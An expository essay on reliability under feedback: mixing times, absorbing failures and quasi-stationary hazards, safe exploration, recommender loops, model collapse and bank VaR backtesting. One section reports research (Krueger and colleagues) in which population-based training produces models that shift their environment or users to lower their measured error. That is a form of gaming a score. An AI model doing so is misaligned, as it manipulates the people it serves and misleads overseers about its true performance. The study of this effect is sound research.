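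Developers also can't reuse a stable sequence of models the way they could reuse a mixture. A mixture can be reused in an environment without memory because drawing at random from the earlier models reproduces the distribution that made it stable. When the environment has memory, each model in the sequence ran in conditions left by its predecessors, and it would face different conditions if it were released again later.

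### How long the long run takes

A long-run rate is of little use if the system reaches it only after its mission has ended. Mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs, from the worst starting state, for its distribution over states to come within a chosen distance of the stationary one. For the original scheduler, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.001 − 0.01 = 0.989, so the gap halves about every 63 steps. The average failure rate per step over a whole mission therefore depends on the mission's length and where it starts:

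| Mission length (steps) | Servers start calm | Servers start strained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.00045 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 0.00092 | 0.0018 |
| No limit | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A 100-step mission that starts calm has about a 3.7% chance of at least one failure. Treating the steps as independent, each with the long-run failure rate, would give 9.5%. For a mission that starts strained, the long-run rate underestimates the risk.

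In the example with ten devices, the signal moves up and down at random with no trend as long as the total averages five. If a signal that started low rises past 1, almost every device becomes inactive, and the controller responds by raising the signal above 5, where it will very probably stay. A low signal will therefore eventually become high, but the average wait is infinite because the signal follows a random walk without a trend. In a run of 1,000 steps, the starting value determines the failure rate.

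Fioravanti and colleagues call the existence of a single long-run distribution only a baseline property. They note that the system's distribution converges to it geometrically under mild extra conditions, meaning the gap shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. Nazarov and colleagues suggest that developers could use their toolkit to tune a system to mix faster.

Even if the failure rate converges geometrically to its long-run value, it may do so too slowly for that value to describe a short mission. If strain began and ended a thousand times less often, with chances of 0.000001 and 0.00001 per step, the servers would still be strained 1/11 of the time and the scheduler's long-run rate would still be 0.001. But the gap between the current expected rate and the long-run rate would take about 63,000 steps to halve. Over a 1,000-step mission, the average rate would be about 0.0001 if the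 servers started calm and 0.01 if they started strained.

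## Failures and changes that cannot be undone

The scheduler in these examples kept running after every failure, so a tester could count its failures over a long run. Often a failure ends the run instead, as when an aircraft crashes or a program deletes the database it depends on. The failed state is then an absorbing state, meaning the system never leaves it once it enters.

If every other state can lead to failure, the probability of having failed rises towards 1 as the run goes on. The chain's stationary distribution puts all of the probability on the failed state, so a well-built system and a bad one both have a long-run failure rate of 100%. *On Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Rumor Models* (Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Sousa Santos, 2026) makes the general point that when absorption is certain, a stationary distribution gives no information about how the process behaves beforehand.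 An engineer needs to know how likely a system that is still running is to fail.

### The hazard among surviving runs

A quasi-stationary distribution is a distribution over the non-failed states such that, if a great many runs start in these proportions, some fail at each step but the survivors stay in the same proportions. According to Ben-Ari and Jiang (2024), in *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains*, the idea goes back to Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies, and Bartlett later coined the term.

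Darroch and Seneta showed in 1965 that if the non-failed states of a finite chain can all reach one another, there is exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and a run that starts from it has a constant hazard.

The hazard comes from the table of transition probabilities between non-failed states. Let Q(i, j) be the chance that a run in state i moves to state j in one step without failing, and let μ(i) be the share of runs in state i. After one step, the share of the original runs in state j is Σ μ(i)Q(i, j), summed over i. If γ is the fraction of all runs that survived the step, the proportions among survivors are unchanged when

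Σ μ(i) Q(i, j) = γ μ(j) for every j

μ is a left eigenvector of the matrix Q, with eigenvalue γ. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix of this kind has only one eigenvector whose entries are all positive, apart from rescaling, and it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The hazard is therefore one minus the largest eigenvalue of Q. Each step multiplies the number of surviving runs by γ, so the chance of surviving k steps is γ^k, as Martínez (2019) shows in *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains*. The survival time is therefore geometric, with mean 1/(1 − γ).

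Suppose now that the scheduler's first failure ends the run:

| From | To calm | To strained | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9989 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Strained | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The matrix Q consists of the first two columns of numbers, and its eigenvalues solve

(0.9989 − γ)(0.98 − γ) = 0.001 × 0.01

The solutions are 0.999415 and 0.979485. The larger one gives a hazard of 0.000585 per step and a mean survival time of about 1,710 steps. Among the surviving runs, 4.9% are strained at any time. Averaging the failure chances in these proportions gives the same hazard, 0.951 × 0.0001 + 0.049 × 0.01 = 0.000585.

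A run that starts elsewhere approaches this hazard as it survives, provided that the chain doesn't cycle through its states in a fixed order. The hazard rises from 0.0001 to 0.00052 by step 100 for a run that starts in the calm state, and falls from 0.01 to 0.00063 by step 300 for one that starts in the strained state. The mean survival times are 1,750 steps from calm and 925 from strained.

Once the hazard is constant, the standard arithmetic for independent demands applies again. Martínez also proves that if a run starts from the quasi-stationary distribution, the time of failure is independent of the state it fails from. In such runs, about 84% of the scheduler's failures come from the strained state, whether they happen at step 10 or step 10,000.

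Roboticists use the same method for legged machines that occasionally fall over. Slides from MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, describe simulation as a computationally intense way to estimate the mean time to a fall, and instead calculate one figure for the whole system from eigenvalues. In *First Passage Value*, Saglam and Byl (2014) use the second-largest eigenvalue of the full matrix, which includes the failed state. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 because a failed system stays failed, so the second-largest is the γ used here. They report that this one number captures most of the dynamics of some systems, even complex ones.

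### What a long safe record shows

The hazard of 0.000585 is lower than the scheduler's failure rate of 0.001 when it kept running after failures, but the scheduler is no safer in either the calm or the strained state. The hazard is lower because strained runs fail a hundred times as often as calm ones, so the runs that remain are mostly those that avoided strain or escaped it quickly. A long safe record is therefore evidence partly that the system works and partly that this run has stayed out of the strained state.

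The effect is stronger in the records than in the present state of the survivors. Colonius and Rasmussen (2020), in *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains*, give the formula that Darroch and Seneta found for the share of past time that long-surviving runs spent in each state. It multiplies each state's share in the quasi-stationary distribution by a weight for how likely a run in that state is to survive far into the future. A strained scheduler is only 0.515 times as likely as a calm one to survive that long. This gives three different answers to how often the servers are strained:

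| Which steps | Share strained | Average chance of failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, if the scheduler keeps running after failures | 9.1% | 0.00100 |
| The current step of surviving runs | 4.9% | 0.00059 |
| Past steps of long-surviving runs | 2.6% | 0.00036 |

If a tester knew the exact chance of failure in each state but took the proportion of time spent in each state from the log of a long-surviving run, the calculated hazard would be 0.00036, about 40% too low.

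The same log also gives misleading rates for how often strain begins and ends. Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, study a process conditioned never to fail, which behaves like a Markov chain with different transition probabilities. When the scheduler is conditioned this way, a calm run becomes strained with probability 0.0005 per step, half the true figure, and a strained run recovers with probability 0.019, about twice the true figure. Including the logs of failed runs would correct these numbers, but adding more data from surviving runs would not.

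### When runs fail before the hazard settles

The constant hazard is useful only if runs last long enough to reach it. Champagnat and Villemonais give two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for differences due to the starting state to shrink at a uniform geometric rate among surviving runs. First, after some fixed time, the distributions of survivors from all starting states must share some minimum overlap. Second, the chance of survival from any starting state must be at most a fixed multiple of the chance from the states in that overlap. For the original scheduler, their bound on the remaining difference halves every 65 steps. The actual difference halves about every 34 steps, which is short compared with the mean survival of 1,710 steps.

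In the slower version of the scheduler, strain begins with a chance of 0.000001 per step and ends with a chance of 0.00001. The eigenvalue gives a hazard of 0.0001, which describes a run that starts calm. A run that starts strained has a hazard of 0.01 and typically fails within a few hundred steps, long before it would recover. The hazard among survivors of a strained start eventually falls to about 0.0001, but only about one such run in a thousand ever becomes calm. After 700 steps, about half of the survivors are calm, but 99.8% of the runs have already failed.

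### Changes in one direction

Some changes never reverse, so the system cannot get from every non-failed state to every other one. Suppose the pump controller's switching wears out its valve and nobody replaces it. The valve starts sound, then becomes worn, then badly worn, and each change has a 0.001 chance of happening per step. The chance of a fatal overflow is 0.0001 per step with a sound valve, 0.001 with a worn one and 0.01 with a badly worn one.

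If many pumps start with sound valves, the hazard among those still running rises gradually:

| Step | Pumps still running | Chance of failure on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00010 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 0.00084 |
| 2,000 | 22% | 0.00101 |
| 3,000 | 8% | 0.00107 |

The limit is 0.0011 per step, higher than the 0.0007 you would get by dividing 1 by the mean lifetime of 1,410 steps. Testing new pumps for their first 100 steps would give an average failure rate of 0.00015 per step, about a seventh of the limit. Testing more new pumps this way would only make that low estimate more precise.

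The limit equals the rate at which pumps leave the sound stage, either by failing (0.0001) or by wearing (0.001). Pumps leave the worn stage at 0.002 and the badly worn stage at 0.01, so most of the longest-surviving pumps stayed sound for an unusually long time. In general, the slowest rate of leaving any stage that a run can reach determines the long-run hazard, as Ben-Ari and colleagues explain, drawing on work by van Doorn and Pollett. If the chance of wear were 0.02 per step, pumps would leave the badly worn stage most slowly. Nearly all long-surviving pumps would then have badly worn valves, and the limit would be 0.01.

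The hazard also depends on the starting state. A pump that starts with a worn valve approaches a hazard of 0.002, while one that starts with a badly worn valve has a hazard of 0.01 throughout. One-way chains can therefore have several quasi-stationary distributions, and *Quasi-stationary distributions for reducible absorbing Markov chains in discrete time* identifies all of them. The valve's stages form a pure death process, in which every change is a step towards failure. Van Doorn and Pollett treat this case, among others, in *Survival in a quasi-death process*.

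Convergence is slower still if pumps leave two successive stages at exactly the same rate. The share of survivors still in the earlier stage then falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, instead of halving at regular intervals. *Quasi-stationary distributions in reducible state spaces* (2022) characterises such slow rates for general chains. By Colonius and Rasmussen's formula, pumps that survived for a very long time would on average have spent half of that time in each stage. Almost all of them would by then have left the first stage, so on average half of a surviving pump's log would describe a valve that it no longer has.

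A quasi-stationary distribution can describe something that almost never happens. Ben-Ari and colleagues study a standard model of rumours in which people stop spreading a rumour once they contact someone who already knows it. The process ends when nobody is spreading the rumour, and in a large population about 20% of people never hear it. But the model's only quasi-stationary distribution puts all the probability on one state, in which everyone has heard the rumour and one person is still spreading it. That state describes the rare rumours that last longest, so using it to predict how a typical rumour spreads would be misleading.

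### Keeping the ability to return

Designers can try to prevent irreversible changes instead of estimating their effects. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for systems that learn by trying unfamiliar actions. They observe that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees assume that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so that the system can eventually recover from any mistake. (They call this ergodicity, using the word more loosely than when it requires a single long-run average.) Most physical systems violate this assumption. For example, a model helicopter cannot take off again by itself after a crash.

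Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as keeping the ability to return to a home state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is δ-safe if a system that follows it until being recalled at a random time can then switch to a return policy and get home with probability at least δ. They don't require certainty because almost any system has a tiny chance of breaking no matter what it does.

A list of forbidden states or actions is not enough to define safety, because safety also depends on how often the system acts. If each use of an action has a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage, the system has about a 95% chance of avoiding that damage over five uses, but only about a 37% chance over 100.

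Another definition of a reversible change, which requires only that a way back exists, is too weak for a system that does not know which way that is. If a robot must guess between two routes home and one leads over a cliff, the existence of a safe route is little help.

A calculation that replaces the designer's uncertainty about the environment with an average can miss permanent failures. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. A robot inside has a 50% chance of being trapped for good. If the calculation treats each attempt as having a 50% chance of opening the door, a robot that keeps trying appears certain to get out.

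Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It lowers the estimated chance of returning wherever the effects of actions are uncertain, so it may rule out some safe policies but never allows one that is unsafe under the designer's beliefs about the environment. A hazard that those beliefs exclude can still strand the system. The algorithm worked on simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, including a map of Martian terrain, and explored more effectively than standard methods that ignored the danger.

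Later work applied the idea to systems that must also learn which places are dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated a rover on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a crater and a hill. The rover used a statistical model to predict unvisited terrain from nearby measurements. Its algorithm explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach. A version that avoided dangerous ground but ignored whether it could return soon got stuck, with no safe path to its next target. A version that considered only whether it could return treated every place as reachable, including dangerous ones.

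The ability to return does not by itself make the hazard constant. Darroch and Seneta's condition concerns what a system actually does, whereas a δ-safe policy only has to keep a return possible. If spare valves are available but nobody fits them, the pump's hazard still rises as before. If a crew instead has a 0.01 chance per step of replacing a worn or badly worn valve with a sound one, the pump can get from any of the three stages to any other. It then has a single long-run hazard of 0.00021, whatever valve it starts with. The effect of the starting valve halves about every 54 steps, and the mean survival time is about 4,800 steps, so nearly every pump survives long enough for the long-run hazard to apply.

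## Evidence from recommenders and from models trained on their own output

A recommender can cut itself off from part of its environment without crashing. Once it stops showing an item, nobody can click on that item, and its records contain nothing that would lead it to show the item again.

### Why unseen items produce no data

A typical recommender runs in a loop. The model predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, and the platform shows the items with the highest predictions. The user clicks on some or none of them, and the platform logs what it showed and what the user clicked. Developers then retrain the model on the log, and the platform uses the new model to choose what to show next.

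Suppose a video service adds two documentaries, which viewers would click on 10% and 20% of the time, and shows each of them ten times. There is an 11% chance that nobody clicks on the better one. If that happens and the other one gets a click, the retrained model ranks the other one first and shows only that one from then on. After a million more showings, the model predicts a click rate of 10%, which matches held-back log entries, but every recommendation is the worse of the two. Collecting more data doesn't help, because all of it is about the same documentary.

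The failure rate is therefore close to zero if a failure is a wrong prediction about an item that the service shows, but 100% if a failure is passing over a better item. The log contains no evidence of the second kind of failure. Showing the lower-ranked documentary in 1% of cases would probably correct the mistake within several thousand showings.

### Narrowing choices and changing tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their 100 simulated users have tastes that never change, so any effect had to come from what the recommender showed. Ten new items arrive at each step. Each user picks one item they haven't had before, based on its position in the list and an imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy it.

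Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders that trained once after 50 steps and then ran for 50 more with recommenders that started after 10 steps and retrained at each of the next 90. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in what the two consumed, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back to it. With repeated retraining, every method except random ordering pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their items. The users who did worst relative to ideal recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

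Chaney and colleagues also warn that records from a live platform favour recommenders that resemble the platform's own. Researchers often test new methods on data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour. A film that the site rarely recommended will appear less often in those data, so a new method gets little credit for recommending it, even if viewers would have liked it.

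Users' tastes may change too. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a number μ. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance. Each click changes the interest by δ, and each showing without a click changes it by −δ, where δ is a fixed number for each item.

If δ is positive, a click makes later clicks more likely, so an interest above 0 tends to rise and an interest below 0 tends to fall. With δ at 0.01, an item that starts with a 62% chance of a click reaches 95% after about 430 showings, if random variation evens out. Clicks also become easier to predict. Over those showings, the average squared error of a perfect forecast of the click chance falls from 0.235 to 0.045. As in Krueger and colleagues' loop, the measured error falls because the task has changed.

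If δ is negative, the user tires of the item with each click, and the interest returns towards 0. When δ is −0.01, the interest stays within about 0.1 of 0 two-thirds of the time, so the click rate settles near 50%.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest weakly degenerate if it eventually strays further from its starting value than any limit one could set, and strongly degenerate if it moves away for good. They prove weak degeneracy under very mild conditions, which the item with negative δ also meets, although it would take an astronomically long time to stray far. Weak degeneracy is therefore compatible with a stationary distribution, but strong degeneracy is not. Strong degeneracy sends the click rate to 100% or 0%, depending on early luck, and requires an extreme interest to keep drifting outwards by at least some fixed average amount per showing. Jiang and colleagues write that every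 item in their simulation behaves this way, but about half of them have a negative δ and don't meet the requirement.

The simulation ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing five of 100 items at a time. All but the one that chose at random soon concentrated on five items. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that knew every item's δ, and next fastest under one that always knew the user's current interests, so better predictions made the problem worse. Adding a little random noise to the rankings of the recommender that knew current interests sped up the drift further, because it then came across items with a larger δ. More noise slowed the drift.

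Adding new items helped, but the number needed depended on the recommender. When the pool grew at a steady rate, interests stopped drifting under the random recommender and under two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items, but kept drifting under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real interests are hidden, so a platform would need some proxy to identify items with a positive δ.

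### How far offline accuracy predicts performance in use

An offline test measures a recommender on stored data before anyone uses it. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) compared offline accuracy with performance in use for 11 recommenders in six simulated environments. In most environments, they tuned each recommender on 100,000 ratings, then let it recommend items, retraining at every step, until it had 200,000 ratings. Better offline accuracy went with higher ratings of the recommended items in all six environments, but past a certain point, further gains in accuracy brought little improvement.

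The exceptions show what an offline test leaves out. One recommender showed the items with the highest average rating, and offline it ranked items about as badly as random choice. Krauth and colleagues ran it in two environments that began with identical data, so no analysis of that data could have told them apart. Where tastes were fixed, the recommender also did no better than random choice in use. Where repeated exposure to a topic raised a user's interest in it, the recommender pushed average interest in two topics from about 3 to above 4.5, and its ratings rose well above those of random choice. Another recommender, a neural network, barely beat random choice at the first step but soon matched the best recommenders after training on the results of its own recommendations.

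The correlation is probably weaker on real platforms. Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings evenly from all pairs of users and items to remove the bias that an earlier recommender leaves in a log. When they started with only 1,000 ratings, making some recommendations at random improved accuracy across all pairs for both methods they tried, but lowered the ratings of one method's recommendations. A live platform couldn't measure accuracy across all pairs, since it collects ratings only for the items it shows.

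A company can instead check how well offline measures predict online results on its own site. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a large experiment on the shopping platform OTTO, which tested recommenders that did better on one offline measure and worse on another. A new measure predicted how often a click led to a purchase, and multiplying it by recall (the share of relevant items that make it into the list) gave a strong proxy for units sold. This evidence comes from real customers, but it covers only one shop and the range of recommenders the shop tried.

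### Field experiments on YouTube and X

Critics have long argued that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that the usual kinds of study can't settle this. Panel studies record what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, while audits that automatically follow recommendations record what YouTube offers but not what a viewer would have watched without the recommendations.

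Their own experiment used browsing records from October 2021 to December 2022 from a panel of 87,988 people in the United States. They chose 125 viewing histories, oversampling far-right ones, which made up about 1% of the total. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. With repetitions, this came to 1,304 runs.

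The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored partisanship on a scale centred on zero and estimated a baseline gap of 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 more widened it by 0.04 to 0.06. The gap stayed the same over the next 60 videos. It varied a lot around these averages, and the regression explained only 3% to 7% of the differences between real and automated viewing.

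They also measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations, which is a kind of mixing time. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage took longer to change, especially after the 120-video history.

So the sidebar's behaviour soon stops depending on its starting state, at least for this change of viewing. But the experiment tests only how viewing changes recommendations, not how recommendations change viewers, because an automated account has no tastes to change. The real viewers had presumably used YouTube before the records began, so the preferences the study attributes to them may include the effects of earlier recommendations. The study also describes YouTube after the company substantially changed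 its algorithm in 2019.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of recommendations on people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The team built its own video site and randomly assigned participants to "slanted" or "balanced" recommendations, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers detected no polarizing effect on attitudes from the more partisan recommendations.

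An effect too small for an experiment to detect may still matter in a loop. If the participants were divided evenly between the four experiments and the two kinds of recommendation, each comparison had about 1,100 people on either side. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and a smaller chance of detecting anything weaker. If one session shifts attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations and the shifts add up without fading, 50 sessions produce a shift of one standard deviation. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, it levels off at 0.2 standard deviations. A short experiment can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in how much of the shift people retain between sessions.

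The kind of content in a feed may matter more than its political leaning. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain discusses an experiment on X during the 2024 US election. It concludes that changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, whereas targeting posts that express animosity has a measurable effect. It adds that the experiment measured only short-term effects and took place at the most heated stage of the campaign, among users whose feeds were already full of politics.

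### Training methods that exploit the loop

In the simulations above, recommenders changed their users as a side effect of showing them what they seemed to like. Krueger and colleagues asked when training would favour such changes because they improve the score. They used the loop described earlier, in which a program can take a shortcut to a lower error by predicting more than 0.5 for the first number.

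Ordinary training almost never found the shortcut. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current round's error, which always pulls the first prediction back towards zero. The benefit comes a round later, after the adjustment is over.

Population-based training often did find this strategy. The method trains many copies of a program in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. If one copy happens to predict above 0.5 for a while, its error falls and the method duplicates it. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The measure of success and each copy's own training rule were the same as before, so checking only those two would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

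The second test was the game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained programs to maximise only the current round's reward, which should lead them to defect every time, but with population-based training, many learned to cooperate.

Even Q-learning, a standard method without any copying, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward for each move. The program made most of its defections right after another defection, when the reward was low as a result, so its average reward for defecting was no higher than for cooperating.

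Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the copies between parallel environments at every step. If a copy makes its environment easier, the next copy to arrive benefits, so the first no longer scores better than the rest. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except that a population of only ten copies with replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

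Context swapping did not work in their simulated news recommender, where ten types of user read ten types of article. Showing an article raises the user's interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders in less time, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away all but one type of user sooner. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and swapping made no significant difference to this. Krueger and colleagues explain that the parallel groups of users become different, so the best recommendations for one group are no longer the best for another.

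The news recommender is a crude model in which users would change under any training method. But the risk doesn't depend on population-based training, because Krueger and colleagues got similar failures in the game with a different outer method that rewarded results over several steps. A company that runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the most accurate one is also selecting on delayed effects. The winner's error rate may be lower partly because it lost the readers who were hard to predict.

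### Whether retraining recovers quality

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining. He assumes that part of each outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. For a video, this is the watch time s it would get on quality alone. If f is the predicted watch time and β is the extra watch time per predicted minute, the average watch time is s + βf. The feedback term βf arises because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions.

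Ordinary retraining settles only if β is between −1 and 1, in line with the earlier convergence theorem. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, with strength δ, so that each retraining gives

new f = (s + βf) / (1 + δ)

A large enough δ makes the predictions settle, at s/(1 + δ − β), however strong the positive feedback is. Suppose two videos would earn 4 and 2 minutes on quality alone, β is 1.5 and δ is 1. The predictions settle at 8 and 4 minutes, while viewers watch for 16 and 8. Both predictions are half the true watch time, so they are wrong, as the repair company's forecasts were under the penalty, but the better video still ranks first. Hardt therefore claims that retraining recovers the ranking but not the absolute numbers.

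A platform could calculate β from three successive models if β stays constant, but it couldn't use the result to correct the predictions when β is above 1, because there is then no sensible stable prediction to recover. For example, the first video's predictions are 0, 2 and 3.5. The second increase is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ gives a β of 1.5. Hardt's formula for the stable model without a penalty, s/(1 − β), then gives an impossible watch time of −8 minutes.

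The ranking can also be wrong if the feedback differs between videos. Suppose the 4-minute video has a β of 0.5, while the 2-minute video has a sensational title and a β of 1.5. With δ at 1, the prediction settles at 2.7 minutes for the 4-minute video and 4 minutes for the 2-minute video, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's formula for varying feedback allows this.

The theorem also requires that every item keep appearing in the data, however rarely. The service that stopped showing the better documentary breaks this condition, so it never recovers through retraining. The assumption of a stable signal fails for Jiang and colleagues' users, because nothing pulls their interests back to where they started when δ is positive. Recovery can be slow even when the assumptions hold. In Hardt's example, a click is 90% due to the model's ranking and 10% due to quality. Each retraining removes a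 tenth of the remaining distortion, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of it.

### Models trained on generated text

Language models create a similar loop when text that one model generates enters the training data of the next. Hardt cites 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, among others, in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost parts of the original distribution or degenerated in other ways, which is known as model collapse. He also cites Bertrand and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found in the same year that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop.

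A toy model shows how text gets lost. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and trains on 1,000 phrases generated by the previous model. A phrase that makes up one in a thousand of the original text has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first generated set. If it doesn't appear, no later model can produce it, so its loss is an absorbing state. After ten rounds, there is an 84% chance that the phrase has disappeared. This is the same kind of random drift that Wright studied in gene frequencies.

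On average, each phrase keeps its share of the text. If 500 such phrases made up half of the original text, they would still make up about half after ten rounds, but only about 80 of them would be left, each about six times as common. The loss would also be hard to detect, because a test set held back from the latest training data lacks the same phrases. The model's failure rate on that test can stay constant even if it fails whenever someone uses a lost phrase.

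Including real data in each training set keeps the loss from being permanent. If 100 of the 1,000 phrases in each set come from the original text, a lost phrase has about a 10% chance of returning in each round. Its frequency then has a stationary distribution whose average is the correct one in a thousand. But the phrase is still missing from about two-thirds of the training sets, compared with 37% if all the text were real. Common phrases are hardly affected.

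Hardt's theorems assume unlimited data in each round, which removes sampling error. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its own output would not change, so the theorems can't describe the loss of rare phrases. They describe how quickly real data correct a model that starts out wrong. If a fraction λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the difference from the real distribution by λ. The fraction of real data can also vary between rounds, and the model converges to the real distribution if those fractions sum to infinity or if any round uses only real data.

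For example, if the shares of real data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks toward zero, because the sum of the shares grows without limit. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the error never falls below half its original size.

Developers rarely throw old data away, so Hardt also considers a pool that keeps every earlier batch. The model still converges if the real share of the whole pool that each round adds sums to infinity, but convergence is much slower. The table gives the number of rounds needed to remove 90% of the initial error, if the starting pool is the same size as each later batch:

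| Real share of each new batch | Train on the new batch only | Keep all earlier batches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 13 |
| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 10% | 22 | more than 10 billion |

Keeping old data therefore helps preserve a good initial pool but is a poor way to repair a bad one. If the original pool is real text, there is no initial error to remove. Any rare phrase in that pool also stays there, so the phrase's share can drift but never falls to zero.

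All of these results depend on developers knowing which text is real. If a fifth of the supposedly real text in the 10% case came from the latest model, the true share would be 8%, and training on new batches alone would need 28 rounds instead of 22. If people also pick up phrases from the model, the real text is no longer a fixed reference. For environments that keep changing, Hardt proves that models with different starting points grow closer as long as the feedback stays below a fixed limit, but they may never settle. Their failure rates would then become the same but could keep changing.

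## Trading systems and the failure rate of risk models

Trading is one of the few fields where a stated failure rate can be compared with a long public record. Large banks forecast each day how much their trading portfolios could lose by the next day, and supervisors count how often actual losses exceed the forecast. The banks' own trades also move some of the prices that determine those losses.

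### The forecast and the count

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a given share of days. At the usual 99% level, a one-day VaR of €30 million means a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than that the next day. A common way to calculate VaR is historical simulation, which applies each past day's market moves, often from a year or more, to the current portfolio. The VaR is then the loss that the portfolio would have exceeded on only 1% of those days. This method assumes that tomorrow's market moves are a draw from the recent past, much as a reliability test assumes that the next demand is a draw from a fixed operational profile.

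A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. An accurate 99% model should average about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, sets out how to check this. Under the current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The bank multiplies part of its capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, and the multiplier rises with each further exception to 2 in the red zone.

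The zones are based on the standard arithmetic for independent demands. BIS calculates that an accurate model has exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of 250-day samples. By the same calculation, it has five or more in about 11% of samples and ten or more in about one sample in 4,000. The test is less reliable at catching bad models. A model whose VaR is exceeded on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, still falls in the green zone about 44% of the time.

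*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the American version of the test compares VaR with the loss that yesterday's portfolio would have made if the bank had held it unchanged. This leaves out whatever the bank bought or sold during the day, but the prices used to value the portfolio still include the effect of the day's trades, both the bank's and everyone else's.

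### Exceptions in 2007–2008 and in March 2020

The Swiss bank UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007, days when its losses exceeded VaR, according to Jorion's *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009). Sixteen came in the third quarter, and *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* describes them as the bank's first since 1998. UBS (2009) reported another 25 in the last quarter of 2008, more than a third of trading days. Deutsche Bank (2019) and its earlier annual reports show a similar pattern, and Abboud and colleagues counted the exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in early 2020.

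| Bank and period | Exceptions | Expected at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2007 | 29 | 2.5 |
| UBS, fourth quarter of 2008 | 25 | 0.6 |
| UBS, first quarter of 2009 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2007 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2008 | 35 | 2.5 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2009 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Nine US banks together, first quarter of 2020 | 57 | 5.6 |

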